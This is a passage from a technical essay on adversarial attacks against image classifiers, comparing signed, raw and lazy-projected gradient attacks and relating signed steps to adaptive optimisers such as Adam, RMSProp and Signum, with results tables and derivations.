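| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | PreActResNet-18 | 13.32% | 14.98% | 12.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ResNet-18 (A) | 25.57% | 25.87% | 25.27% |
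| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ResNet-18 (B) | 14.19% | 19.11% | 13.37% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50 | 42.02% | 42.57% | 41.88% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 29.00% | 28.56% | 27.85% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 30.08% | 30.45% | 30.08% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | WideResNet-50 | 19.35% | 21.75% | 18.97% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 11.77% | 12.31% | 11.03% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 12.88% | 13.69% | 12.68% |

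With the larger CIFAR-10 budget, raw steps trailed signed steps by up to 4.9 points, and RGD led signed steps by 0.3 to 0.8 points. On the same four networks with a budget of 8, RGD's lead was between 0.03 and 0.36 points. Raw steps did beat signed steps on one of the ImageNet networks above and on three of five CIFAR-100 networks with a budget of 16. RGD gave the lowest accuracy in 17 of the 19 comparisons and tied with the signed attack in the other two. RGD's leads are small, but the signed attack's standard deviation over five runs was mostly below 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. RGD's lead was often larger in transfer attacks.

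The differences were much larger when Yang and colleagues used the attacks for adversarial training. A ResNet trained on 5-step RGD examples kept 44.67% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, against 29.32% for one trained on 5-step PGD examples. The RGD-trained network was less accurate on clean images, at 76.35% against 84.41%. An attack that is usually less than a point stronger seems unlikely to raise accuracy under attack by 15 points when used for training. Testing the networks with a more varied set of attacks would show whether the gain is real, because a network can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to others.

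### The hidden variable is lazy projection

RGD works with a hidden perturbation $h_t$, which starts at zero. At each step it clips $h_t$ to the box, computes the gradient at the clipped image and adds the raw gradient to the unclipped $h_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha\, \nabla J\big(x + \mathrm{clip}(h_t)\big).$$

After the last step, the attack clips once more and returns the result. Each step takes no more computation than a PGD step, but the attack also has to store $h_t$.

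Suppose the budget is 8 and the perturbation to one pixel starts at 0, then receives four updates of +10, +6, −4 and −4. The projected gradient method clips after each update, so the perturbation moves to 8, 8, 4 and 0. Clipping discards the information about how large the first two updates were, so the two smaller negative updates are enough to return the perturbation to 0. RGD keeps an unclipped hidden value, which moves to 10, 16, 12 and 8, so the clipped perturbation stays at 8 throughout. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of raw gradient steps to this loss of information.

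The method is not new to optimisation theory. Adding up the updates from $h_0 = 0$ gives

$$\mathrm{clip}(h_t) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\alpha \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} g_s\Big),$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient at the clipped image of step $s$. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2026), in *Partially Lazy Gradient Descent for Smoothed Online Learning*, give the same formula, with the sign reversed for minimisation, as the definition of lazy gradient descent. They contrast it with the greedy version, which projects each new point and continues from there. The two versions coincide when there is no constraint and the step size is constant, but they generally differ in a box. Another name for the lazy version is dual averaging, a method that *Convex Optimization* (2014) credits to Yurii Nesterov. RGD is therefore dual averaging applied to an attack, with a constant step size. Yang and colleagues do not cite this literature.

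Their description of RGD as turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one is not quite right. To solve the unconstrained problem, an attacker would differentiate $J(x + \mathrm{clip}(h))$ with respect to $h$. Carlini and Wagner had already considered this approach for keeping pixel values in their valid range, calling it "clipped gradient descent". They warned that once a value passes the limit, its derivative is zero, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring it back. RGD avoids this problem by adding the gradient at the clipped image to $h$ as though there were no clip. BinaryConnect, which trains networks with two-valued weights, uses the same method, collecting gradients in a hidden copy of the weights that can take any value. *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (2021) also traces this update to dual averaging, so RGD was not the first use of the idea on a non-convex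 problem.

There is another way to write the lazy update, which shows how close it is to a signed step. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) proves that accumulating gradients and then projecting is equivalent to solving a small optimisation problem at every step. For an attack, that problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \;\; \delta^\top \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} g_s \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

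The first term is a linear loss whose gradient is the sum of all the gradients so far. The second penalises large perturbations and weakens as $\alpha$ grows. In the limit of large $\alpha$, only the linear term matters and the solution is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_s g_s)$, so RGD becomes a signed attack even though its formula contains no sign function. With the step size that Yang and colleagues chose, about 29% of pixel values had not reached the edge of the box after seven steps, so their gradient magnitudes still mattered.

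Mhaisen and Iosifidis also explain why lazy methods tend to move less than greedy ones. A new gradient causes no movement if it leaves the best point for the summed gradients unchanged, and otherwise its effect shrinks as the sum grows. But a large sum can outweigh an important change in the gradient's direction, so the method may respond late. *Stochastic Composite Least-Squares Regression with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2017) describes how the unprojected variable moves far from the allowed set over time. If a pixel's unprojected value has drifted that far, it takes many reversed gradients to move the pixel off the edge.

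Seven steps leave little time for such a drift. When Yang and colleagues ran 5, 10 and 20 steps with a budget of 16, RGD's lead over the signed attack shrank as the number of steps grew. They attribute this to the steady movement from taking the sign. A slow response from RGD could produce the same pattern, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Do larger moves do more damage?

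Yang and colleagues argue that signed steps beat raw steps because they move the pixel values further. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, output weights $w_1$, first-layer weights $W_2$ and a squared-error loss $J$. If $\delta_t$ is the clipped perturbation at step $t$, and $J_t$ the loss there, then

$$J_{t+1} - J_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\; |w_1|^\top |W_2|\, |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \,\Big(\sqrt{J_{t+1}} + \sqrt{J_t}\Big).$$

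The theorem only puts an upper bound on the gain, so it does not support their conclusion that a larger change in the perturbation leads to a larger gain. It rules out a large gain from a tiny move, but it also holds when a large move lowers the loss.

Yang and colleagues' measurements count against the conclusion. After three steps, the signed and raw attacks had reduced accuracy to almost the same level, 46.74% and 46.70%. Over the next four steps, the raw attack moved the average pixel value by a total of 5.1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and reduced accuracy by another 2.2 points, while the signed attack moved it by 4.0 and reduced accuracy by 3.6 points. RGD moved the average value by 2.2 and still finished with the lowest accuracy of the three. The raw attack did not lack movement in these later steps, but much of that movement may have been back and forth. Yang and colleagues also remark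 that raw steps did not converge consistently.

The first-step results fit the argument just as poorly. Raw steps changed pixel values less on average than signed steps did (3.0 against 4.3), yet reduced accuracy further, to 58.74% against 65.51%. This doesn't contradict the optimality of FGSM, because the signed attack in this test was not FGSM: it started from a random point in the box and took a step shorter than the budget. The raw attack started from the original image. The starting point mattered much less after seven steps, when the signed attack left 43.20% accuracy from a random start and 43.27% from the original image, and RGD left 42.91% and 42.88%.

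The first step also shows that RGD's advantage over plain raw steps does not come only from its hidden variable. Both methods start from the original image, and their formulas are identical until a value passes the edge. But RGD was already 3.1 points ahead after one step, with 34.5% of values at the edge against 24.2%, probably because its step size was larger. The hidden variable may make the larger step size usable, since it stops one strong gradient from moving a pixel value across the box. Comparing the methods at equal step sizes would show how much the step size and the hidden variable each contribute.

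### Unequal steps that keep the sign

An attacker can also keep the sign of the gradient but vary the step length between pixel values. Liu and Tsang divide the gradient by its largest absolute coordinate, multiply by a constant $b$ and round each result to a whole number. Where the scaled gradient is smaller than 1 in magnitude, they use the sign instead, because most coordinates would otherwise become zero and those pixel values would never change. With $b = 1$, this is the ordinary signed step.

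Their method did best in short attacks with large budgets. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 16, ten steps of their method left 24.91% accuracy, compared with 28.98% for PGD. After 100 steps, the figures were 13.87% and 14.02%. With a budget of 8, PGD was slightly stronger at 100 steps. On MNIST, PGD needed 60 steps to match 20 steps of their method.

Liu and Tsang attribute their attack's advantage over PGD to the relative gradient magnitudes that its steps preserve, but those steps are also longer. With the same $\alpha$, and before clipping, every pixel value moves at least as far as in a signed step, and the one with the largest gradient moves $b$ times as far. If they kept their MNIST step size of 0.01, 20 signed steps could move a pixel value by at most 0.2, although the budget was 0.3. PGD with longer steps might have closed much of the gap.

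In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by keeping the average step length the same. They multiplied each coordinate of the signed gradient by a new random number between 0 and $2a$ at every step, and compared this with a signed step of fixed length $a$. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after 20 steps was 45.92% with random lengths and 47.04% with the fixed length. After 100 steps the difference was 0.09 percentage points. On MNIST it was 0.84 points after 100 steps and 0.91 after 500.

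Random step lengths contain no information about the gradient's magnitude, so an attack can improve on equal steps without recovering that information. Chiang and colleagues think that randomness helps the attack escape poor local maxima. They also note that the superiority of signed over raw gradients "has puzzled the robustness community since its discovery", and suggest that the abrupt changes in a signed gradient may help in the same way. They did not test this suggestion against raw steps.

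### Adam and automatic step sizes

Some of the best-known white-box attacks have used Adam, which keeps a record of past gradient magnitudes. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works instead of fixing a budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a loss that falls to zero when the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tried Adam and gradient descent with and without momentum, and all three found solutions of identical quality. Adam found them much faster, so they used it almost exclusively. In their tests, the choice of loss made a threefold difference to solution quality, and cross-entropy did worst.

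In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used Adam with a max-norm budget. Their loss was the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest other logit. They started from a random point in the box, took an Adam step instead of a raw gradient step and projected the result back into the box. They too chose Adam for speed, because it "tends to converge faster for this problem". Neither study compared Adam with signed steps of a tuned length. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the optimiser as an interchangeable component and combines both plain gradient steps and Adam with the same losses and norms.

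Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein, keeps the signed step for max-norm budgets and adapts its length to the progress of the attack. The first step has length $2\varepsilon$, which is enough to move every pixel value with a nonzero gradient from anywhere in the box to its edge. In a 100-step attack, the algorithm checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step length did not change at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. A momentum term gives 75% of the weight to the new step and 25% to the previous movement.

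Auto-PGD therefore uses the same step length for all pixel values and shrinks it over time, whereas an adaptive optimiser sets a separate multiplier for each value. Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 networks against six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step lengths, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits lowered Auto-PGD's figure to 48.53%. On these networks, the choice of loss affected robust accuracy several times more than the rule for the step length did.

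Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two other attacks in AutoAttack, a package they proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. In a 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues traced the development of attacks from early methods such as FGSM and PGD to techniques that use momentum, adaptive step sizes and more advanced ways of making examples transfer.

Yang and colleagues tested whether raw gradients could improve Auto-PGD. They replaced the first two of its 100 steps with RGD steps and attacked 11 robust networks. After those two steps, accuracy was between 0.6 and 3.0 points lower than with Auto-PGD alone. After all 100 steps, the difference was between 0 and 0.33 points.

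## The sign as a diagonal preconditioner

Signed attacks seem to throw the gradient's magnitudes away, while AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam keep the gradient and rescale it. But taking the sign is also a form of rescaling. For a coordinate with a nonzero gradient,

$$\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{g_i}{|g_i|} = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^2}} .$$

Let $V_t$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the current squared gradients. The same equation for the whole vector is

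$$\mathrm{sign}(g_t) = V_t^{-1/2} g_t, \qquad v_{t,i} = g_{t,i}^2 .$$

A signed step of length $\alpha$ is therefore a gradient step in which coordinate $i$ has effective step size $\alpha/|g_i|$. For the earlier gradient $(3, 1, -1, 0.5)$, the effective step sizes are $\alpha/3$, $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$.

Tao and colleagues (2025) conclude that the PGD attack is a projected gradient method whose step sizes depend only on the current gradient. This result is weak on its own, because any update that moves every coordinate in the direction of its gradient equals some positive diagonal matrix times the gradient. WITCHcraft's random step lengths also fit this description. The result is useful because AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam also compute their multipliers from squared gradients, but include gradients from earlier steps.

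The projection also stays the same. AdaGrad's theory uses a distance that weights each coordinate differently, which in general changes the nearest allowed point. In a box, each coordinate has its own limits, so clipping each coordinate gives the nearest point whatever the weights.

### From the current square to past squares

To get AdaGrad, replace the current square with the average of all squares so far and let the step size shrink:

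$$v_{t,i} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{t}}\, V_t^{-1/2} g_t\Big).$$

The two factors of $t$ cancel, which leaves the AdaGrad rule given earlier, with a plus sign.

Tao and colleagues have published two versions of the link to signed attacks, and both are correct, although their formulas look inconsistent. Tao and colleagues (2023) keep the step size $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ and set $v_{t,i} = g_{t,i}^2/t$, so the factors of $t$ cancel and the update is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$. The 2025 paper sets $v_{t,i} = g_{t,i}^2$, which gives the PGD attack if the step size is a constant $\alpha$. The step size from one version should not be combined with the $v_{t,i}$ from the other. Using $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ with $g_{t,i}^2$ gives signed steps that shrink over time, and using a constant $\alpha$ with $g_{t,i}^2/t$ gives signed steps that grow.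 The first mistake is easy to make because the 2025 paper's own AdaGrad algorithm uses $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$.

AdaGrad divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of its squared values so far. If the sum keeps only its latest term, the quotient is the coordinate's sign. The sum has only one term at the first step, so AdaGrad begins with a signed step.

### Zero gradients and the stabilising constant

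The identity fails where a gradient is exactly zero, because it requires dividing zero by zero. Deep-learning software normally returns 0 for the sign of 0, so a signed attack leaves that pixel value unchanged. *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) defines the sign of 0 as 1, which is harmless in its analysis because random noise keeps the gradient from being exactly zero. An attacker who computes the exact gradient for one image works without this noise and can encounter exact zeros. In the defence with oversized logits that Croce and Hein examined, the gradient was zero almost everywhere.

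With the stabilising constant $\delta$ in the divisor, a zero gradient gives a zero step. Adam adds the constant outside the square root, as does the 2023 attack paper (in the form $\delta/\sqrt{t}$), while the 2025 paper adds it inside. With only the current square in memory, the two options are

$$\frac{g_i}{|g_i| + \delta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^2 + \delta}} .$$

Both formulas are close to the sign for large gradients. For gradients well below a threshold, about $\delta$ in the first formula and $\sqrt{\delta}$ in the second, both multiply every coordinate by nearly the same number, so the update is nearly a scaled gradient step. With Adam's default of $\delta = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-5}$ moves a pixel value by 99.9% of a full signed step under the first formula but only 10% under the second. Most of the MNIST gradients that Liu and Tsang measured are smaller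 than the second formula's threshold of $10^{-4}$, so an attacker who moves the constant inside the root without making it smaller may largely undo the normalisation.

### Three steps of one coordinate

Suppose one coordinate has gradients of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 in three successive steps. The table gives its movement in units of $\alpha$, ignoring the stabilising constant. RMSProp uses a decay rate of 0.9 and Adam uses its default settings, both with bias correction.

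| Step | Gradient | Sign | Divided by root of running average | AdaGrad | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

At the second step the average squared gradient is $(1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505$. Its square root is 0.71, and dividing the gradient of 0.1 by that gives 0.14. AdaGrad's extra factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$ reduces this to 0.10. Adam moves further than RMSProp because its running average of the gradient still includes the large first value.

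The overall scale of the gradient does not affect any of the methods, but only the sign is also unaffected by changes in scale from one step to the next. If the gradient stayed at 0.1 after a first value of 1, RMSProp would not reach half of a full signed step until step 15, and division by the root of the running average would not do so until step 33. Many attacks stop after 10 or 20 steps, so one large early gradient can keep a pixel's steps small for most of the attack. If the order is reversed (0.1, 0.1, 1), division by the root of the running average gives steps of 1, 1 and 1.7, so a sudden increase in the gradient produces a step longer than the signed one.

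### Adam without memory, and Adam's first step

When Adam's memory parameters, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are both zero, $m_t = g_t$ and $v_t = g_t^2$, and the bias corrections divide by 1. The update becomes $\alpha g_t/(|g_t| + \delta)$, which is a signed step apart from the stabilising constant $\delta$. Bernstein and Newhouse derive this for training, and *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses it to connect Adam to signed attacks.

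Adam's first step is signed even with its memory switched on. After one gradient, the bias-corrected averages are

$$\hat m_1 = \frac{(1-\beta_1)\, g_1}{1-\beta_1} = g_1, \qquad \hat v_1 = \frac{(1-\beta_2)\, g_1^2}{1-\beta_2} = g_1^2 ,$$

and the memory parameters cancel. FGSM is therefore one step of Adam on the pixel values, with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, a plus sign and a negligible $\delta$. An attack that runs Adam for many steps, such as the one by Uesato and colleagues, begins with the same move as a PGD attack with the same starting point, loss and step length. Without bias correction the first step would still be signed, but about 3.2 times longer at Adam's default settings.

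As $\beta_2$ rises from 0 to 1, the preconditioner changes from that of a signed step to that of AdaGrad, with RMSProp in between. Kingma and Ba show that, with $\beta_1 = 0$, the bias-corrected average of squared gradients approaches the plain average as $\beta_2$ approaches 1, and a step size of $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$ then gives AdaGrad. Long and colleagues get the plain average without taking a limit, by setting $\beta_2 = 1 - 1/t$ at step $t$.

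### MI-FGSM as signed descent with momentum

Setting only $\beta_2$ to zero does not give signed momentum. The update would be $m_t/|g_t|$, which becomes very large when the current gradient is small but past ones were not. To get a sign, the divisor has to come from the momentum itself:

$$\mathrm{sign}(m_t) = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{m_t^2}} .$$

In training, this method is called Signum. It keeps a moving average $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$ and moves each weight by $\alpha$ against the sign of $m_t$.

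MI-FGSM uses almost the same update, but to increase the loss. It omits the factor $1-\beta$, which has no effect because a positive factor common to all steps doesn't change the sign. Omitting it also allows a decay factor of 1, which in a moving average would give new gradients no weight.

The remaining difference is that MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the running sum, which can change the sum's sign. For example, a pixel's gradient might be +0.001 when the L1 norm is 1, and then −0.01 when the norm is 100. With a decay factor of 1, the plain sum is −0.009, while the normalised sum is $0.001 - 0.0001 = +0.0009$, so Signum and MI-FGSM would move the pixel in opposite directions at the second step. Carlini and Wagner found that gradients can grow enormously during an attack, in which case unnormalised momentum would give the early steps almost no weight and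 behave much like I-FGSM.

Tao and colleagues (2023) express MI-FGSM as an extended form of heavy-ball momentum, in which each step adds a fraction of the previous movement. The inverse L1 norm replaces the step size, and each coordinate gets a multiplier of $1/|m_{t,i}|$. Long and colleagues point out that clipping to a box loosens the correspondence, because it shortens the previous movement, which heavy-ball momentum reuses, but does not change MI-FGSM's total of past gradients.

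### Adam as a sign and a damping factor

With its memory on, Adam can still be split into a sign and a length. Balles and Hennig rewrite its update, ignoring $\delta$, as

$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} = \mathrm{sign}(m_t) \cdot \Big(1 + \frac{v_t - m_t^2}{m_t^2}\Big)^{-1/2} .$$

The sign gives the direction for each weight, and the second factor shortens the step. If the gradient's distribution changes slowly, $m_t$ estimates its mean and $v_t$ its mean square, so $v_t - m_t^2$ estimates its variance. A weight whose gradient has no variance takes a full signed step. The factor is 0.71 when the gradient's standard deviation equals the size of its mean, and 0.45 when it is twice as large.

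This damping is close to the factor that minimises the expected squared error of a noisy sign. Suppose that the sign of a mini-batch gradient is correct with probability $\rho$, and that an optimiser multiplies it by $\gamma$. The expected squared distance from the true sign is $\gamma^2 - 2\gamma(2\rho - 1) + 1$, which is smallest at $\gamma = 2\rho - 1$, so the best factor is zero when $\rho = 1/2$. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation equal to the mean, $\rho$ is 0.84 and the best factor is 0.68, close to Adam's 0.71. However, the calculation takes the true sign as the target, so it does not explain why an optimiser should use signs. Adam also applies the factor to the sign of an average, not to that of a single mini-batch gradient.

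Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, prove that $v - m^2$ is exactly a variance estimate only when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. In that case, it is a running estimate of how far new gradients fall from the previous average. With Adam's default settings, $v - m^2$ can be negative. If a coordinate's gradient is zero for a long time and then jumps to 1, $m$ is 0.1 and $v$ is 0.001, so $v - m^2$ is −0.009. Adam then takes a step about 3.2 times as long as a sign step. In an attack with exact gradients there is no sampling noise, and $v - m^2$ reflects changes in the gradient as the attack changes the image.

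Balles and colleagues (2020) tested how much the damping matters by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with ordinary Adam and two altered versions. One version shuffled the damping factors randomly among the weights, and the other replaced them all with their average. Both trained about as well as ordinary Adam, which suggests that assigning the right factor to each weight contributed little.

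They shuffled and averaged separately within each weight matrix, convolution filter and bias vector, which preserved differences between these groups and changes over time, either of which might matter. When Orvieto and Gower replaced the variance term with a fixed constant in training language models, the result improved little, if at all, on Signum. In a toy problem with nine weights in three groups, they found that the variance term differed between groups and changed during training. The two results are compatible if Adam benefits from damping whole groups of weights at the right times but doesn't need the right factor for each weight.

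### From Rprop to Adam

The connection between signs and adaptive optimisers is older than adversarial examples. Bernstein and Newhouse trace it to Rprop, short for "resilient backpropagation", which Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun developed in the early 1990s. Rprop uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, computed over the whole training set, and gives each weight its own step length. The length grows if the sign is the same as in the previous step and shrinks if it changes. With fixed lengths, Rprop would be plain signed descent.

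Sign-based updates work badly with small mini-batches. Suppose a weight has a gradient of +1 on four mini-batches and −4 on a fifth. The gradients sum to zero, but five signed steps leave the weight three steps from where it started. RMSProp divides each gradient by a root mean square that changes slowly from one mini-batch to the next. With a divisor of 2, the weight takes four half-steps one way and a double step back, so it ends where it began. A white-box attacker usually has the exact gradient for one image, which is closer to the full-batch setting Rprop was designed for.

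Adam followed in 2014, the same year as FGSM, and added an average of the gradients and bias correction. Some versions of RMSProp already had momentum, but Kingma and Ba note that these accumulated the rescaled gradients, whereas Adam averages the gradients before rescaling. If RMSProp with momentum keeps no memory of past squared gradients, each rescaled gradient is just its sign, so the update is an average of signs. Orvieto and Gower tried averaging signs when training language models, and it did worse than taking the sign of the averaged gradient.

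Kingma and Ba also linked Adam to natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient using the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and they noted that $v_t$ approximates its diagonal. Balles and Hennig objected that Adam divides by the square root of $v_t$, not by $v_t$ itself. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) found Adam's geometry badly misaligned with that of natural gradient descent, although Adam lowered the loss faster than the alternatives tested. It concludes that a variant of signed descent may describe Adam more accurately. *Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective* (2025) uses the sign view to prove that Adam converges at a rate of $O(1/T^{1/4})$, without the logarithmic factor in earlier results.

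### How close signed momentum comes to Adam

If Adam is mostly a signed method, Signum should train networks nearly as well. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) reported that it does, with similar performance and stability when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are close. Later, larger comparisons have found a gap between the two optimisers.

Orvieto and Gower trained more than 1,300 language models and tuned each method carefully. Their main comparison used models with 160 million parameters and 3.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. Four of their results separate the two kinds of memory:

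| | No memory of past squares | Memory of past squares |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | Signed descent: 36.78 | RMSProp: 27.04 |
| Momentum | Signum: 23.23 | Adam: 21.86 |

Using past squared gradients lowers perplexity by 9.7 without momentum but by only 1.4 with it, so the two provide much of the same benefit. The remaining difference still matters, because Adam matched Signum with only three quarters of the training budget. Neither bias correction nor the stabilising constant explains this difference.

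Orvieto and Gower say that Signum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training counterpart of raw gradient steps in an attack. That figure depends on a weak SGD baseline, which reached a perplexity of 53.62. Limiting the size of each coordinate's update lowered SGD's perplexity to 33.40, and Signum closes 88% of the gap between that version and Adam.

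*ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) repeated the 160-million-parameter setting and found a larger gap. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, reached 22.79, against 25.25 for Signum, 26.71 for RMSProp and 38.31 for AdaGrad. The difference between RMSProp and AdaGrad suggests that discounting old squared gradients matters a great deal over a long training run.

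The paper's own method, ZEMA, is a test of the idea that damping expresses confidence in the sign. It uses the agreement between the gradients of individual examples in the current batch to estimate the probability that the sign is right, and scales each step accordingly. It then averages the scaled steps over time, but keeps no record of past squared gradients. ZEMA finished at 22.18, slightly better than AdamW, although AdamW was ahead for about the first third of training. A measure of agreement within a single batch can therefore replace Adam's running average of squared gradients, at least in this setting.

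The size of the gap also depends on the training set-up. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 methods. In models with 124 million parameters, Signum did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but performed comparably to AdamW with batches of 262,000, as one would expect if noise in small batches makes signs unreliable. But at 720 million parameters it fell behind again, even with batches of a million tokens. Sequence length may also matter. Semenov and colleagues used sequences of 512 tokens, and when Orvieto and Gower shortened theirs from 2,048 to 512, Signum's deficit fell from about 1.4 to 0.7.

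Results for Lion, another optimiser that takes the sign of a mixture of current and past gradients, disagree more sharply. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found it 1.07 times as fast as AdamW on a small language model, whereas Dadsetan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.10, much worse than with either AdamW or Signum. The two tests used different models and datasets, and the results don't show which difference was responsible.

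Most of these comparisons involve noisy mini-batch gradients. Training on the full dataset at every step removes that noise and is the closest parallel to a white-box attack. Orvieto and Gower cite a 2023 study by Kunstner and colleagues in which both Adam and signed momentum beat SGD under those conditions. Long and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that Adam did better than the signed methods.

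## Where signed attacks and adaptive optimisers differ

The identity that rewrites signed attacks as preconditioned gradient steps explains little by itself, because the same form also fits WITCHcraft's random step lengths and would fit arbitrarily chosen step lengths.

The form excludes only updates that move some coordinate against its current gradient. MI-FGSM makes such an update whenever the accumulated and current gradients have opposite signs in some coordinate, and Adam with momentum can too.

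The methods differ in how their multipliers depend on past gradients. The table leaves out momentum and the stabilising constant, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

| Method | What sets a coordinate's multiplier | Can the multiplier rise? | Longest possible move in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient step, fixed α | Nothing | No | No limit |
| Signed step | The current gradient | Yes, by any amount | α |
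| AdaGrad | All squared gradients so far | No | α |
| RMSProp, decay rate 0.999 | Mostly the last 1,000 or so squared gradients | Yes, gradually | About 32α |

The last figure is $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, a limit that Xie and colleagues (2024) give for a sudden, very large gradient. They add that each coordinate's average speed should still be close to $\alpha$. A signed step moves all coordinates equally at every step, whereas RMSProp evens out their movement only over time, so it requires a different convergence theory.

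### Two kinds of smoothness

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *A Tale of Two Geometries* whether adaptive optimisers and their memoryless versions use the shape of a loss in the same way. They measure progress for both families by the L1 norm of the gradient, but their guarantees for the two families depend on different smoothness constants.

For signed descent, the constant is the $L_\infty$ defined earlier, which limits how much the gradient can change, in L1 norm, when no coordinate moves by more than one unit. For Adam-type methods, it is the adaptive smoothness constant $\Lambda$. To find it, give each coordinate its own curvature allowance $h_i$, and require that for every image $x$ and every direction $\delta$

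$$\big|\delta^\top \nabla^2 J(x)\, \delta\big| \;\le\; \sum_i h_i\, \delta_i^2 .$$

The smallest possible total of the allowances is $\Lambda$.

Signed descent moves every coordinate by the same $\alpha$, so the right-hand side is always $\alpha^2\sum_i h_i$ and only the sum of the constants $h_i$ matters. Balles and colleagues describe the individual constants as detail that sign-based methods cannot exploit. RMSProp moves coordinates by different amounts, and bounding them all by the longest possible move would make the guarantee far too weak. Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore add up the movement one coordinate at a time, which requires a separate constant for each.

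A quadratic with two variables shows how the constants can differ. Let $J(x, y) = \tfrac12x^2 + xy - \tfrac12y^2$, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A move of $(u, v)$ changes the gradient by $(u+v,\; u-v)$. The absolute values of these two numbers always add up to twice the larger of $|u|$ and $|v|$, so $L_\infty = 2$. For the adaptive constant, the allowances have to satisfy

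$$(h_1-1)(h_2+1) \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (h_1+1)(h_2-1) \ge 1 .$$

Adding the two conditions gives $h_1h_2 \ge 2$. The total is then at least $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, with equality when $h_1 = h_2 = \sqrt2$. If the quadratic is instead $\tfrac12ax^2 + bxy + \tfrac12cy^2$ with no downward curvature, both constants equal $a + c + 2|b|$.

Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that $\Lambda$ is at least $L_\infty$ and at most $d$ times larger. For quadratics, Grothendieck's inequality keeps the ratio below 1.8 in any number of dimensions. A large gap requires a loss whose curvature is concentrated in different coordinates at different points, because $L_\infty$ depends only on the worst single point, while $\Lambda$ depends on one fixed set of allowances that must cover every point.

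Cross-entropy, as a function of the logits, is a loss of this kind. Its curvature is greatest when two classes each have probability 50% and their logits move in opposite directions, which gives $L_\infty = 1$. Any two classes could be that pair, so every logit needs an allowance of ½, and these add up to $\Lambda = K/2$ for $K$ classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $L_\infty$ is still 1 but $\Lambda$ is 500. The network between the pixels and the logits may widen or narrow this gap. In a ReLU network the gradient also jumps where two linear pieces meet, so neither constant is finite and the theory is only a guide.

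When gradients are exact and the loss need not be convex, the guarantees after $T$ steps of minimisation are

$$\min_t \|g_t\|_1 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\Delta L_\infty}{T}} \;\;\text{(signed descent)}, \qquad \min_t \|g_t\|_1 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\Delta \Lambda}{T}} \;\;\text{(RMSProp)},$$

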